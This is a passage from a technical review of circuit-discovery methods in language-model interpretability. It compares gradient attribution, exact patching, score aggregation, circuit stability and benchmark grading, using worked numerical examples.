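| Intact | EAP-IG | 0.581 |
| Intact | Single ablation | 0.603 |
| Intact | Attribution patching | 0.650 |
| Name movers removed | Gradient | 0.767 |
| Change from intact to removed | Estimates from AtP* | 0.938 |
| Change from intact to removed | Exact ablation | 0.941 |

Every method failed to find the backups when applied only to the intact model, where exact ablation did slightly worse than the gradient estimate. When each method compared the two states, the estimates did almost as well as exact ablation. The gradient's inaccuracy therefore wasn't the main obstacle to finding the backups.

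The method requires knowing which units to remove first. When Gong and colleagues removed other sets of three heads whose removal did similar damage, the figure fell to 0.40. The evidence outside this circuit is also weaker. The ranking agreed with directly measured repair in 11 of 12 tests on other sets of heads and prompts, but the average rank correlation was only about 0.12.

Removing a circuit doesn't always reveal a backup. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* removed the circuit it had identified and ran EAP-IG again on the remaining edges. In all four models, the new circuits had a faithfulness near zero. As the paper notes, this doesn't rule out a backup spread over many more edges.

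### Repair as released opposition

A part that seems to compensate for an ablation may have been cancelling some of the removed unit's effect before the ablation. Suppose a unit c with activation 1 adds 3 to the metric directly, and a later unit responds to c by subtracting 2, so the metric is 1. Removing c removes both the 3 and the −2, so the metric falls by only 1. The later unit seems to have made up for two thirds of the loss of 3, but it has only stopped subtracting.

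Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that this explains most of what researchers call self-repair. They studied four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters that had to judge whether a statement was true or false. In each model, one or two neurons accounted for a little over half of the verdict. Ahmad and colleagues varied the signal λ in these neurons from its normal strength (λ = 1) through none (λ = 0) to fully reversed (λ = −1), and measured how much each later unit contributed to the verdict. The contribution followed a straight line:

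contribution = own part + γ × λ

If a unit's own part is 1 and γ is −3, it contributes −2 normally and 1 when the signal is gone. Ahmad and colleagues call a unit with a negative γ a *counterweight*. Of 81 later units, 68 had a γ that reliably differed from zero, and 52 of these were counterweights. Lines fitted at three signal strengths predicted the contributions at two others with a typical error of 9 per cent of the unit's range. The contribution of a backup that switches on would instead stay flat until the signal was weak enough and then jump.

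This is good evidence that these units respond in proportion to the signal. But Ahmad and colleagues selected units that promote or suppress words for truth and falsity, so the high share of counterweights may not be typical. They also found that the linear relationship no longer holds when the signal goes far past full reversal.

Both explanations may be right. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) removed ten *retrieval heads* from Pythia-410M one at a time. As more were removed, the backup heads contributed more, and the heads that normally suppress copying did so less, until their suppression was almost gone by the tenth removal. The difference matters for gradient scores because a counterweight already affects the intact model's output, so its slope isn't zero and an ordinary backward pass can find it, but that pass can't find a backup that is completely dormant.

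### Cancellation between paths

A unit's direct and total effects are very different when the unit also triggers another part of the network that counteracts it. *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* retells an example from philosophy. A boulder rolls towards a hiker, who sees it, ducks and survives. The boulder threatens the hiker directly but also causes the ducking that saves them, so overall it makes no difference to whether they live.

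When effects cancel, the gradient score is still exact if everything is linear. In the example with 3 and −2, the score of 1 is exactly the effect of removing c. But if one of the paths is nonlinear, a small error on that path can become a large relative error in the total. Suppose a unit's direct effect is 10 and its indirect effect is −9, so the total is 1. If the gradient overestimates the size of the indirect effect by 10 per cent, it gives −9.9, and the score is 0.1, a tenth of the true total.

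In 2024, Kramár and colleagues added a correction for this to AtP*, called *GradDrop*. It works as follows:

1. Choose a layer and put a stop-gradient on everything it adds to the residual stream.
2. Run the backward pass and compute the score of every unit.
3. Repeat for every other layer.
4. For each unit, add up the absolute values of its scores and divide by the number of layers minus one.

The division leaves out one layer because a unit scores zero when the stop-gradient is on its own layer. Suppose the unit in the example is in the first of five layers and its whole indirect effect passes through the third. Its five scores are 0, 0.1, 10, 0.1 and 0.1, so GradDrop gives it 10.3 / 4 = 2.6. This is higher than the true effect of 1, but it moves the unit up the list for exact patching. In a network with 36 layers, the same unit would score only 0.38, since most of the passes don't block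 the indirect path.

Because GradDrop takes absolute values, its scores also have no sign and don't add up to the metric. A unit whose two effects really cancel will score too high. GradDrop needs one backward pass per layer, or about half as many if the software reuses intermediate results.

On the Barcelona prompt in Pythia-12B, GradDrop greatly improved the ranks of the most important neurons that attribution patching had missed. Kramár and colleagues divided the size of each neuron's direct effect by the size of its total effect, a ratio that should be large if the direct and indirect paths cancel. The ratio was 5.35 and 12.2 for two of the three worst misses, compared with a median of 0.77 among neurons with a direct effect. The third had no direct effect, so if cancellation caused the miss, it must have been between indirect paths.

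GradDrop helped less when Kramár and colleagues used many prompt pairs, because the cancellation usually depended on the particular pair. For neurons in that setting, they recommend plain attribution patching. GradDrop also does little for dormant backups, since it changes only the backward pass and leaves the network in its normal state. In the max(p, b) example, b's slope is zero whichever layer we block. In Gong and colleagues' test, GradDrop scored 0.665, barely above attribution patching at 0.650.

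### The gap between gradients and causes in small transformers

In *Hidden Heroes and Gradient Bloats*, Ye (2026) reports that gradient rankings can be almost unrelated to causal importance and attributes this to redundancy. Ye trained four-layer transformers, with four heads and one MLP per layer, to reverse or sort lists of 3 to 7 numbers, and tested them on lists of 8 to 11. Ye measured the importance of each of the 20 components by replacing its output with the average output and recording the drop in accuracy.

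The rank correlation between this drop and the gradient score averaged 0.72 over nine networks for reversal and 0.27 over ten networks for sorting, where it ranged from −0.18 to 0.64. Replacing outputs with zero instead gave similar averages of 0.73 for reversal and 0.34 for sorting.

Ye's gradient score is the overall size of the gradient of the loss with respect to a component's weights (the value matrix of a head or the output matrix of an MLP), adjusted for the number of weights. This differs from activation times gradient. An activation enters only indirectly, because the gradient for a weight is the activation it receives times the gradient at its output. The score also has no sign, uses no baseline and does not multiply by the weight itself.

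The two scores can differ a lot. Suppose a weight of 0.1 receives an activation of 10, and the metric's slope with respect to the weight's output is 1. The output is 1, so activation times gradient is also 1, which is the effect of removing the weight if the metric is linear. But the gradient with respect to the weight is 10. Ye's correlations are therefore evidence about a common pruning rule, but they don't show how well activation times gradient would have done on the same networks.

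The ablations are more relevant to redundancy. In the sorting networks, Ye's score tended to overrate heads in the second layer and underrate heads in the last. Removing one overrated head lowered accuracy by an average of 3.1 percentage points, while removing all of a network's overrated heads at once lowered it by 43.8. The networks had 3.5 overrated heads each on average, so adding up the individual effects would predict a fall of about 11 points, about a quarter of the actual fall. Ye describes the joint damage as 14 times what the individual results predict, but that figure compares it with the average effect of removing a single head.

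Some of the remaining excess may come from measuring accuracy. Suppose two components each add 2 to the logit difference and the rest of the network subtracts 1, for a total of 3. Removing one component leaves a difference of 1, so the answer is still right, but removing both leaves −1, so the answer is wrong. The two look redundant when measured by accuracy, even though their effects on the logits add up and a gradient score of 2 for each would be correct.

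The joint results also cast doubt on single ablation as the standard behind the correlation of 0.27. When Ye removed the two most overrated components from each sorting network, accuracy fell by 25.4 points on average, compared with 13.9 for the two most underrated. The results varied widely between networks, but they suggest that the gradient ranking was partly right about components that had little effect when removed alone. For reversal, removing the underrated pair did more damage, lowering accuracy by 36.4 points, compared with 10.1 for the overrated pair.

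Ye expects the gap to widen in larger models, because natural language tasks involve more redundancy and complexity. This is plausible but untested, and Ye leaves pretrained models such as GPT-2 and Llama to future work. A correlation over 20 components can also change a lot if only a few of them swap places. In addition, all the tests used lists longer than any in training, and the networks often failed on these even when intact.

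## Averaging scores over inputs and positions

An activation-times-gradient score describes one input. To say what a unit does in general, researchers combine its scores over many inputs, and usually over many token positions too. Suppose four units have the following scores on 100 inputs:

| Unit | Scores | Average | Average absolute value | Average when active |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | +5 on half the inputs, −5 on the other half | 0 | 5 | 0 |
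| B | +5 on every input | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| C | +50 on one input, 0 on the rest | 0.5 | 0.5 | 50 |
| D | +1 on every input | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The plain average is the right estimate of how much ablating a unit would lower the metric on average. For A it is 0, even though ablating A would change the metric by 5 on every input. The absolute average captures this effect, but it doesn't separate A from B, which always helps. C ranks below D by either average, even though C determines the answer on the one input where it is active.

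Absolute averages also accumulate errors. Suppose a unit has no effect, but its estimated scores are +1 and −1 equally often. These errors cancel in the plain average, but the absolute average is 1, the same as D's.

Averaging scores over inputs can weaken edges that matter for only some of them. In addition to the princess example, Bushnaq and colleagues traced "The prince lost his crown" and found 95 of the princess graph's 150 pieces at the same positions in the new graph. The pieces that carry femaleness from "princess" were missing. Averaging the two graphs would leave the shared edges from "lost" at about full strength but halve the strength of the edges that make the model choose "her".

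### How VPD combines edge scores

For a summary of the whole dataset, VPD adds up an edge's scores over all inputs and pairs of positions, then divides twice:

combined edge = sum of edge scores / (sender's total causal importance × receiver's root mean square activation)

Each edge score already includes the sender's causal importance as a factor, so the first division produces a weighted average. If a sender's activation times gradient is 6 and its importance is 0.5 on every token, each edge score is 3, but the average is 6. The division also removes the effect of frequency. If senders C and D have an importance of 1 whenever they are active, their averages are 50 and 1. These averages rank C above D, but they no longer reflect that C matters on only one input in 100.

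The second division makes receivers with large and small activations comparable. Doubling a receiver's activation everywhere doubles both the edge scores and the root mean square, so the result stays the same. However, the root mean square covers all tokens, including those where the receiver is inactive. Suppose two receivers each get 5 of their activation of 10 from one sender. If one is active on every token, its root mean square is 10 and the edge is 0.5. If the other is active on one token in 100, its root mean square is 1 and the edge is 5, although the sender supplies half the activation in both cases.

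For edges whose scores cancel across inputs, Bushnaq and colleagues compute a second version that replaces the receiver's activation with its absolute value in the backward pass. This reverses the sign of the score wherever the receiver's activation is negative. If a sender contributes +5 when the receiver is at 8 and −5 when it is at −8, the ordinary sum is 0 and the new sum is 10, because the sender pushed the receiver further from zero both times. If the sender contributes +5 when the receiver is at 8 and −5 when it is at 3, both sums are 0, although the absolute scores add up to 10. The second version therefore measures whether the sender increases the magnitude of the receiver's activation.

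### Weights between features that never fire together

Another approach ignores inputs and uses the raw weight between two transcoder features, which is the dot product of one's decoder vector with the other's encoder vector. Ameisen and colleagues found that these weights are often misleading. Millions of features share one residual stream, so nearly every pair has some connection, and the weight can be large between two features that are never active together. They call such a connection *interference*, and it never affects the network's behaviour on real text. For a feature that promotes the names of games, many of the largest raw weights connected it to features with no clear relation to games.

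They corrected for this by multiplying the raw weight by statistics of the features' activations. The *expected residual attribution* (ERA) is

ERA = weight × average over all tokens of the sender's activation, counted as 0 where the receiver is inactive

Weak activations often have several unrelated causes, so a second version gives more weight to tokens where the receiver is strongly active. This is the *target-weighted* version, TWERA:

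TWERA = weight × average of (sender's activation × receiver's activation) / average of receiver's activation

Suppose a receiver is active on two of ten tokens, with activations of 1 and 9, and five senders connect to it.

| Raw weight | Sender's activation where receiver is 1 | Sender's activation where receiver is 9 | ERA | TWERA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 6 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 6 | 0.3 | 2.7 |
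| 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| −5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.05 | 80 | 80 | 0.8 | 4 |

The sender with a weight of 4 is active only on tokens where the receiver stays off for other reasons, so both corrections rightly remove it. The sender with a weight of −5 may keep the receiver off on the remaining tokens, but the corrections remove it too. The last sender has almost no connection to the receiver but ranks first because it is so active.

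Ameisen and colleagues report that TWERA handles inhibition badly and gives large values to many connections with tiny raw weights, so the ranking depends heavily on which features are active together. Both measures also leave out paths through attention. Still, when the researchers ranked the game feature's connections by TWERA, many more of the connections made sense.

They also tried restricting the features instead of reweighting them. They ran 10,000 addition prompts, covering every pair of numbers from 0 to 99, and kept only features that were active on at least 10 of them. Most of the raw weights between these features were interpretable. For example, features for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9 promoted answers ending in 5. The restriction works because features from the same narrow domain have more chances to be active together, but the resulting graph describes only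 addition.

### Separating token positions

Most automatic methods give an edge one score for the whole prompt by adding up its scores at every position. *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery* (Haklay, Orgad and colleagues, 2025) describes two ways this goes wrong. First, positive and negative scores can cancel, so an edge that scores 100 at one position and −100 at another totals 0. Second, an edge that scores 2 at one position and 0 at another totals 2, so it ranks below an edge that scores 1.5 at both.

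To see how much this matters, they ranked the edges of GPT-2 small on the Mary-and-John task with and without adding signed scores across positions. The two rankings differed in 17.1 per cent of their top 1 per cent of edges, compared with 3.9 per cent in a control that used one method on different subsets of the data. Ranking edges by their largest absolute score at any position, instead of by the sum of their absolute scores, changed 17.5 per cent of the top 1 per cent, compared with 3.6 per cent in the same kind of control.

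Their method, *position-aware edge attribution patching* (PEAP), gives each unit a separate copy at every position. Edges within a position get the usual EAP score. Edges between positions run through attention. To score one, PEAP replaces a single query, key or value vector with the corresponding vector from the contrasting prompt, recomputes the head's output exactly, and multiplies the change in output by the gradient at that output.

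Combining these scores over many prompts is easy only if the prompts line up word for word. When they don't, Haklay and colleagues divide each prompt into labelled spans. In sentences about how long a war or the Black Plague lasted, for example, "war" and "Black Plague" both fill the subject span, although they have different numbers of tokens. PEAP adds up the scores within each span, then averages these sums over prompts.

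They compared PEAP with EAP, which merges positions, on GPT-2 small and Llama-3-8B. They used 500 prompts to find each circuit and 500 to test it. The tasks were Mary-and-John, naming a later year, and a gender-bias test in which the model must work out whom a pronoun refers to. Circuits that separated positions were highly faithful at much smaller sizes, and on the later-year task in GPT-2 small they needed orders of magnitude fewer edges for similar faithfulness. Some of this gain is expected, because a merged circuit must keep an edge at every position or at none. PEAP also scores edges between positions, which EAP doesn't have, so separating the positions may not explain the whole difference.

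The choice of spans affects how faithful the circuits are. When a language model chose the spans from the text alone, it put all four digits of the starting year into one span, and the small circuits were less faithful. When the researchers also showed it which tokens had large activation-times-gradient scores, it separated the first two digits from the last two, as a human had done, and the circuits were about as faithful as those based on human spans. Scores of opposite sign can still cancel within a span or between prompts.

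### How much the averages vary

Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, measured how much an edge's score changes from one input to the next. In GPT-2 small, the standard deviation of an edge's exact patching effect was often about half its mean, while the standard deviation of EAP's estimates often exceeded their mean. The effects therefore vary across inputs, and estimating them with gradients adds more variation.

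Averages can be reliable even when scores vary widely between inputs. If the standard deviation equals the mean, an average over 1,000 independent inputs has a standard error of about 3 per cent of the mean. But when researchers use a cut-off to turn the averages into a circuit, even a small change in an average can move an edge across the cut-off.

Méloux and colleagues measured this with the *Jaccard index*, the number of edges two circuits share divided by the number that appear in either. They created 100 new versions of each dataset by *bootstrapping*, or drawing inputs at random from the original so that some appear several times and others not at all. Across three models and three tasks, the circuits EAP-IG found on these versions had an average Jaccard index of 0.56. The average was 0.79 for newly generated datasets and 0.80 for paraphrased prompts.

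They tentatively suggest an index of 0.8 under bootstrapping as the minimum for calling a circuit stable. This is strict for small circuits, since two seven-edge circuits that differ in one edge have an index of 6/8 = 0.75. The circuits they compared in one Llama model had 3 to 33 edges.

The method of combining scores mattered even more. On the later-year task in that model, they changed EAP-IG's aggregation from a sum to a median and its baseline from an average activation to the contrasting prompt. The two resulting circuits had 28 and 10 edges and a Jaccard index of 0.086, so they shared only three edges. Yet the circuits disagreed with the full model about equally often, on 19 and 20 per cent of inputs.

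### Filtering out unstable edges

Nikankin, Arad and colleagues (2025), in *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task*, used bootstrapping to choose edges. They first computed EAP-IG scores on ten samples of the data. In GPT-2 small on the Mary-and-John task, 9.1 per cent of edges scored positive on some samples and negative on others, as did 6.5 per cent in Qwen-2.5 on multiple-choice questions. Their filter averages each edge's score over ten bootstrap runs and keeps the edge only if a 95 per cent confidence interval lies entirely on one side of a threshold.

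On validation data for six model-task combinations, the filter improved all six results when the goal was to find edges that raise performance. It made four of the six worse when the goal was to match the full model, which also requires edges that lower performance. An edge with an unstable average may still have large effects on individual inputs, as A does, so removing it can make a circuit less like the full model.

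The filter is also more lenient than it appears. The standard deviation across bootstrap runs already estimates the uncertainty of an edge's average, but Nikankin and colleagues divide it by the square root of the number of runs. With ten runs, this makes the interval about a third as wide as it should be. An edge with an average of 1 and a standard deviation of 1 gets an interval from 0.4 to 1.6 and passes a threshold of zero, although the usual interval, from −1 to 3, would include zero.

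Better estimates can reduce the variation too. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (Wu, Tonin and Cevher, 2026) changes EAP-IG so that it multiplies each gradient by how far the activation moves in that step, a weighting that EAP-IG leaves out. They found circuits on four samples of 1,000 prompts each, for three tasks and four models. Between samples, the new method's circuits overlapped at least as much as EAP-IG's, and they were about as faithful.

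### Different circuits for the same task

Some of the variation in scores between inputs arises because the network uses different circuits for them. Wu and colleagues identified a circuit separately for each of 1,000 subject-verb prompts in GPT-2 small. The prompts fell into two groups according to their sentence template. Circuits overlapped substantially within a group and hardly at all between groups, so an average over both would mix two different sets of edges. In one case, they took a circuit that should have promoted plural verbs and patched it on a different prompt, and the model favoured singular verbs instead.

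This is consistent with the index of 0.80 for paraphrased prompts, because Méloux and colleagues compared circuits averaged over whole datasets. Two such averages can be alike even if individual prompts within each dataset use different circuits. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (Franco, Tassis and colleagues, 2026) also reports clusters of circuits for the Mary-and-John task, found with a method that needs only one forward pass. The attention heads received different signals in different clusters.

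Low overlap isn't enough to show that a network uses different mechanisms. The 75 copying circuits of Makou and colleagues had different edges but worked on one another's inputs. To check that their tests could detect a real difference, Makou and colleagues trained small transformers to copy a token from the prompt after one cue and give a memorised answer after another. Ablations confirmed that six of these networks used different parts for the two rules, and their circuits differed in function as well as in structure. Makou and colleagues varied the words within a fixed format, while Wu and colleagues varied the format, which may be why only Wu and colleagues found signs of different mechanisms.

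Averaging faithfulness over inputs causes a separate problem. On one input, Wu and colleagues found a circuit whose faithfulness was about 20 away from the ideal value of 1, although most circuits for the same template did well. Faithfulness divides by the full model's change in the metric, which can be close to zero. Suppose the full model's changes on two inputs are 0.01 and 0.5, and the circuit's are 0.11 and 0.4. The circuit is wrong by 0.1 each time, but its faithfulness is 11 on one input and 0.8 on the other, for an average of 5.9. Adding up the changes before dividing gives 0.51/0.51 = 1, a perfect score, but only because the errors cancel.

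### Consistency and specificity

A circuit that describes a task should contain mostly the same units from one example to the next (*consistency*), and it should matter more to that task than to others (*specificity*). *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* measured both for six tasks, including addition, logic puzzles and science questions, in five models with 2 to 4 billion parameters. Each task's circuit contained the units that scored in the top 10 per cent on at least half of 1,000 examples.

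In the table, reuse is the share of an example's own top units that belong to the task's circuit, given as the median over models and tasks. The specificity gap is how many more percentage points of accuracy a task loses from ablating its own circuit than from ablating another task's circuit.

| Units | Scores | Reuse | Specificity gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads and whole MLPs | EAP-IG | 88.6% | 0.7 |
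| Heads and whole MLPs | RelP | 78.4% | 5.4 |
| Single neurons | EAP-IG | 3.9% | 29.4 |
| Single neurons | RelP | 4.5% | 26.8 |

Circuits of heads and MLPs were consistent, but ablating one task's circuit damaged other tasks about as much as that task. In Llama-3.2-3B, the circuits for all six tasks shared 17 units, 14 of them whole MLPs. Neuron circuits were specific to their task, but few of their neurons recurred from example to example. Sparse autoencoder features in Gemma-2-2B behaved much like neurons.

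The low reuse of neurons may partly reflect the rule that a unit must rank highly on at least half of the examples. A unit that detects when one number ends in 6 and the other in 9, like the features Ameisen and colleagues found, is relevant to only about 2 per cent of random additions. It could be essential to all of those additions and still be left out of the circuit, just as C falls below D in an average. A lower threshold would include such units, along with more units that rank highly by chance.

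Changing the scoring method also changed which units were in a circuit more than changing the task did. The circuits of heads and MLPs that EAP-IG and RelP found for the same task had an average Jaccard index of 0.23, while the circuits that EAP-IG found for two different tasks had an index of 0.56.

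## Testing the scores against what the network does

EAP-IG and RelP often choose different units for the same task, so we need to test which ranking is better. The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB), from Mueller and colleagues, turns each ranking into circuits and runs them. It covers four language models, from GPT-2 small to the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. The tasks are Mary-and-John, addition and subtraction, multiple-choice questions about an object's colour, and school science questions. Every prompt comes with a fixed contrasting prompt.

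### From a ranking to a grade

To grade a ranking of edges, MIB goes through these steps:

1. Keep the top 0.1 per cent of edges and give all the others their values from the contrasting prompt.
2. Measure the circuit's faithfulness, with the logit of the right answer minus the logit of the wrong one as the metric.
3. Repeat with 0.2, 0.5, 1, 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100 per cent of the edges.
4. Plot faithfulness against the share of edges kept, and compute an area from the curve.

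If f(k) is the faithfulness of the circuit that keeps a share k of the edges, the two grades are

CPR = area under f(k), from k = 0 to k = 1

CMD = area between f(k) and 1, over the same range

CPR stands for *integrated circuit performance ratio*, and higher is better. CMD stands for *integrated circuit-model distance*, and lower is better.

Half of the range over which the area is measured lies between the last two sizes, 50 and 100 per cent. If a ranking's circuits do nothing until they contain half the edges, faithfulness rises from 0 to 1 over the second half of the range, which gives a CPR of 0.25 and a CMD of 0.75. Random rankings get almost exactly these values, so a CPR of 0.25 means total failure. Circuits with at most 1 per cent of the edges are the only ones small enough for a person to study, but they make up only a hundredth of the range.

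### Signed and absolute rankings

CPR can exceed 1 because some edges push the network away from the right answer. Suppose a network has four edges that add 2, 2, 2 and −3 to the metric, so the full network scores 3 and the empty one scores 0. A circuit with only the three positive edges scores 6, so its faithfulness is 2.

For CPR, MIB ranks edges by their signed scores, so edges with negative scores come last. For CMD, it ranks them by absolute value, because a circuit that behaves like the full network must also include the edges that push the output away from the right answer. The table shows the results of each ranking on this network when every score is exactly right.

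| Order | Faithfulness with 1, 2, 3 and 4 edges | CPR | CMD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed: 2, 2, 2, −3 | 0.67, 1.33, 2, 1 | 1.13 | 0.54 |
| Absolute: −3, 2, 2, 2 | −1, −0.33, 0.33, 1 | −0.13 | 1.13 |

MIB would give this method the CPR from the first row and the CMD from the second. Suppose another method wrongly gives the negative edge a score of 0. That edge then comes last in both orders, so the method gets the same CPR of 1.13 and a better CMD of 0.54. Edin and colleagues object to CMD because it can penalise a method for correctly detecting a negative edge.

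CPR has the opposite fault. It gives higher scores to circuits that favour the right answer more strongly than the full network does, even though such circuits no longer behave like the full network.

### How the edge scores rank

Edin and colleagues compared their method, GIM, with others on 11 combinations of model and task. GIM uses the EAP formula but changes the backward pass: it freezes the normalisation denominators, halves the gradient at products and softens the attention softmax. These are the averages:

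| Edge scores | CPR | CMD |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.27 | 0.75 |
| EAP | 0.93 | 0.08 |
| EAP-IG, interpolating activations | 1.30 | 0.10 |
| EAP-IG, interpolating inputs | 1.56 | 0.07 |
| GIM | 2.13 | 0.07 |

GIM had a higher CPR than EAP-IG on inputs in all 11 combinations. The largest gap was for Qwen-2.5 on multiple-choice questions (2.47 against 1.16). On CMD, GIM was no better than EAP-IG and hardly better than plain EAP. Edin and colleagues suggest that GIM is better at telling positive edges from negative ones, which would raise CPR but not help with CMD. This fits the two ranking rules, but they didn't test it by comparing the signs of GIM's scores with those of exact effects.

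Scores can earn a high CPR without accurately estimating the effects of patching. Results for exact patching of single edges are available for three of the combinations. GIM scored clearly higher than exact patching on two of them (2.02 against 1.21, and 2.47 against 0.85) and slightly lower on the third (2.24 against 2.30). Exact patching measures what one edge does while the rest of the network is intact, but a small circuit runs with nearly everything else ablated. An edge that matters little in the intact network can therefore be essential in the circuit.

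### Removing one correction at a time

As we saw earlier, GIM ranks input tokens much worse without the half rule and slightly worse without the softened softmax. Edin and colleagues also tested GIM without frozen denominators. They scored tokens instead of edges because that takes less compute. The table averages their results over the same 30 combinations of model and dataset. The first measure is the fall in the output as the highest-scoring tokens are removed, which should be large. The second is the fall as the lowest-scoring tokens are removed, which should be small.

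| Version | Removing top tokens | Removing bottom tokens |
|---|---|---|
| All three changes | 0.67 | 0.29 |
| Without frozen denominators | 0.55 | 0.56 |
| Without the half rule | 0.36 | 0.60 |
| Without the softened softmax | 0.66 | 0.32 |

Without frozen denominators, the first measure got worse in 22 combinations and better in 6. Five of those 6 used Qwen-2.5 3B. The second measure got worse in all but one combination.

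The effects of the changes also depend on each other. With an ordinary backward pass, the first measure averaged 0.38. Freezing the denominators alone brought it to 0.39, the half rule alone to 0.49 and the softened softmax alone to 0.37, while all three together brought it to 0.67. Freezing the denominators raised the average by 0.01 by itself but by 0.12 when the other two changes were in place. A researcher who tested each change separately would have dropped two of the three.

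### Two results that seem to disagree

Arora and colleagues, in their paper on neuron circuits, report that RelP is the best attribution method on MIB. A later paper with the same first author, by Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026), in *Matryoshka Attribution*, ranks it near the bottom. The later paper used 12 combinations of model and task and scored whole units (attention heads and MLPs) instead of edges. Average CPR on the validation data was:

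| Scores for whole units | CPR |
|---|---|
| Activation times gradient | 0.46 |
| RelP | 0.72 |
| Integrated gradients, 5 steps | 0.82 |
| RelP without frozen attention | 0.85 |
| Integrated gradients, 10 steps | 1.30 |
| GIM | 1.31 |
| AttnLRP | 1.32 |

In seven of the 12 combinations, activation times gradient scored between 0.25 and 0.32, which is close to total failure.

The earlier claim is weaker than it sounds because it rests on CMD for one model, Llama 3.1. There, the best variant of RelP only tied with plain EAP on average and had the best score outright on only one of five tasks. The stronger evidence for RelP comes from the subject-verb task, which differs from both MIB tests in several ways.

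| | Subject-verb test | MIB, earlier paper | MIB, later paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the method ranks | Single neurons | Edges between heads and MLPs | Whole heads and MLPs |
| Baseline for scoring | Contrasting prompt | Contrasting prompt | Contrasting prompt |
| Replacement in the test | Average activation | Contrasting prompt | Contrasting prompt |
| Main model or models | Llama 3.1 | Llama 3.1 | Four models |
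| Grade | Faithfulness and completeness | CMD | CPR |
| Result for RelP | Nearly perfect with about 200 neurons | 0.08 | 0.72 |

The choice of model explains part of the gap. On the six Llama combinations in the later paper, RelP averages 0.80 and ten-step integrated gradients 1.18, so the gap shrinks from 0.58 to 0.38.

The arithmetic results for Llama 3.1 suggest that the rest comes from the size of the units and the grade, which both changed while the model and type of task stayed the same. With edges, RelP's CMD on arithmetic was a perfect 0.00. With whole units, its CPR was 0.35 on addition and 0.36 on subtraction, not far above total failure.

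Ranking mistakes do more damage when a method scores whole units instead of edges. GPT-2 small has only 157 units, counting the input, and 12 of them are MLPs. If a method ranks one essential MLP near the bottom, every circuit up to half the network's size will leave it out and may fail. A method that scores edges can misjudge some of that MLP's connections and still keep others. *Matryoshka Attribution* found that the weak gradient methods disagreed with its own ranking mainly about MLPs, and much less about attention heads. Grading by signed score can make the mistake worse, because an essential MLP with a large score of the wrong sign goes to the bottom of the ranking. It would stay near the top if units were ranked by absolute score.

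Papers also differ in what they call RelP. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues left the attention weights unfrozen when they compared RelP with exact patching, but both papers compared here freeze them. On the Mary-and-John task, letting gradients through the attention weights raised the CPR from 0.25 to 1.41 for GPT-2 small but lowered it from 1.11 to 0.41 for Llama 3.1. Freezing the attention weights can therefore make the ranking work or fail, depending on the model.

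These differences could explain the disagreement, but neither paper varied them one at a time. The later paper ran the subject-verb tasks with single neurons but left RelP out of that test. Including it would have given the most direct comparison.

### What the 200-neuron result shows

Llama 3.1 8B has 32 layers of 14,336 neurons, or 458,752 neurons at each token position, so a circuit of about 200 is very small. It is this small partly because Arora and colleagues used the neurons inside each MLP as units. When they instead used the entries of the MLP's output vector, they needed circuits about 100 times larger. Each neuron has its own nonlinearity, which can push training toward using neurons separately. The output matrix then mixes the neurons, so individual output entries have no special role.

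The test was also less strict than MIB's. It set the discarded neurons to their average activations but did not ablate the attention heads, which could still move information between tokens. The 200 neurons are therefore enough to restore the behaviour when the attention heads are intact and the model only has to choose between two forms of a verb.

Arora and colleagues also tested their scores by changing activations. They asked the instruction-tuned version of the model for the capital of the state containing Dallas. By RelP's scores, 257 neurons each contributed at least 0.5 per cent of the combined value of the top five logits. The researchers picked 23 with clear descriptions and sorted them into six groups, such as "Texas" and "say a capital". They then multiplied each group's activations by a constant between −4 and 4. Scaling five of the six groups changed the model's top answer.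 Suppressing the "Texas" group made the model name capitals of other states, which fits the group's description.

The researchers repeated the test on 50 such questions for one neuron in the "say a capital" group. Changing this neuron alone could switch the top answer from the capital to the state on most of them. This is good evidence that the scores can identify neurons that control an answer. It is weaker evidence about the many high-scoring neurons that the researchers left out because the neurons' descriptions were unclear.

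### Learning the ranking

The main proposal of *Matryoshka Attribution* is to train the scores. Each unit starts with a score of 0, and training repeats four steps:

1. Choose a random number k of units to keep.
2. Give each unit a mask of sigmoid(score + c), choosing c so that the masks add up to k.
3. Replace each unit's activation with a mixture of its own value and its value on the contrasting prompt, using the mask as the share of its own value.
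4. Run the network and use the gradient to adjust the scores so that the right answer gains.

With scores of 2, 0 and −2, the masks are about 0.71, 0.25 and 0.04 when k = 1, and 0.96, 0.75 and 0.29 when k = 2. Every mask rises with k, so the smaller circuits fit inside the larger ones. Older methods that train masks need a separate run for each circuit size.

The method starts out as a gradient score. While all scores are 0, every unit has the same mask, and the network's state is partway between its states on the two prompts. The paper proves that the first step of ordinary gradient descent then gives, on average, a version of integrated gradients that puts the most weight on the middle of the path. This step also subtracts the average score, which doesn't affect the ranking.

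In later steps the scores differ, so the units with low scores are mostly ablated, and the gradient measures what each unit does in a network that resembles the circuit under test. The improvement seems to come from this. With learning switched off, the average CPR for whole units was 1.33, about the same as for integrated gradients. With learning it was 2.06, and with ten times as many steps it was 2.30. The standard version used 500 backward passes per task, while ten-step integrated gradients used between 1,000 and 10,000.

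Exact patching did worse than ten-step integrated gradients. On the test data, breaking the working run one unit at a time gave a CPR 0.92 below the learned ranking's, while integrated gradients was 0.77 below. Restoring one unit at a time in the broken run was 1.78 below, no better than a random ranking (1.79 below). In the AND network from the first section, restoring either unit alone also does nothing. Restoring single units fails as a test when a behaviour needs many units at once, even if every measurement is exact.

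For edges, the learned ranking averaged a CPR of 6.59 on the validation data, compared with 1.61 for ten-step EAP-IG. On the Mary-and-John task in GPT-2 small it reached 10.59, which means that, averaged over all sizes, its circuits favoured the right name more than ten times as strongly as the full model did. This is an odd success for a method meant to explain the model. Training increases the same logit difference that CPR measures, so the method learns to leave out edges that reduce it.

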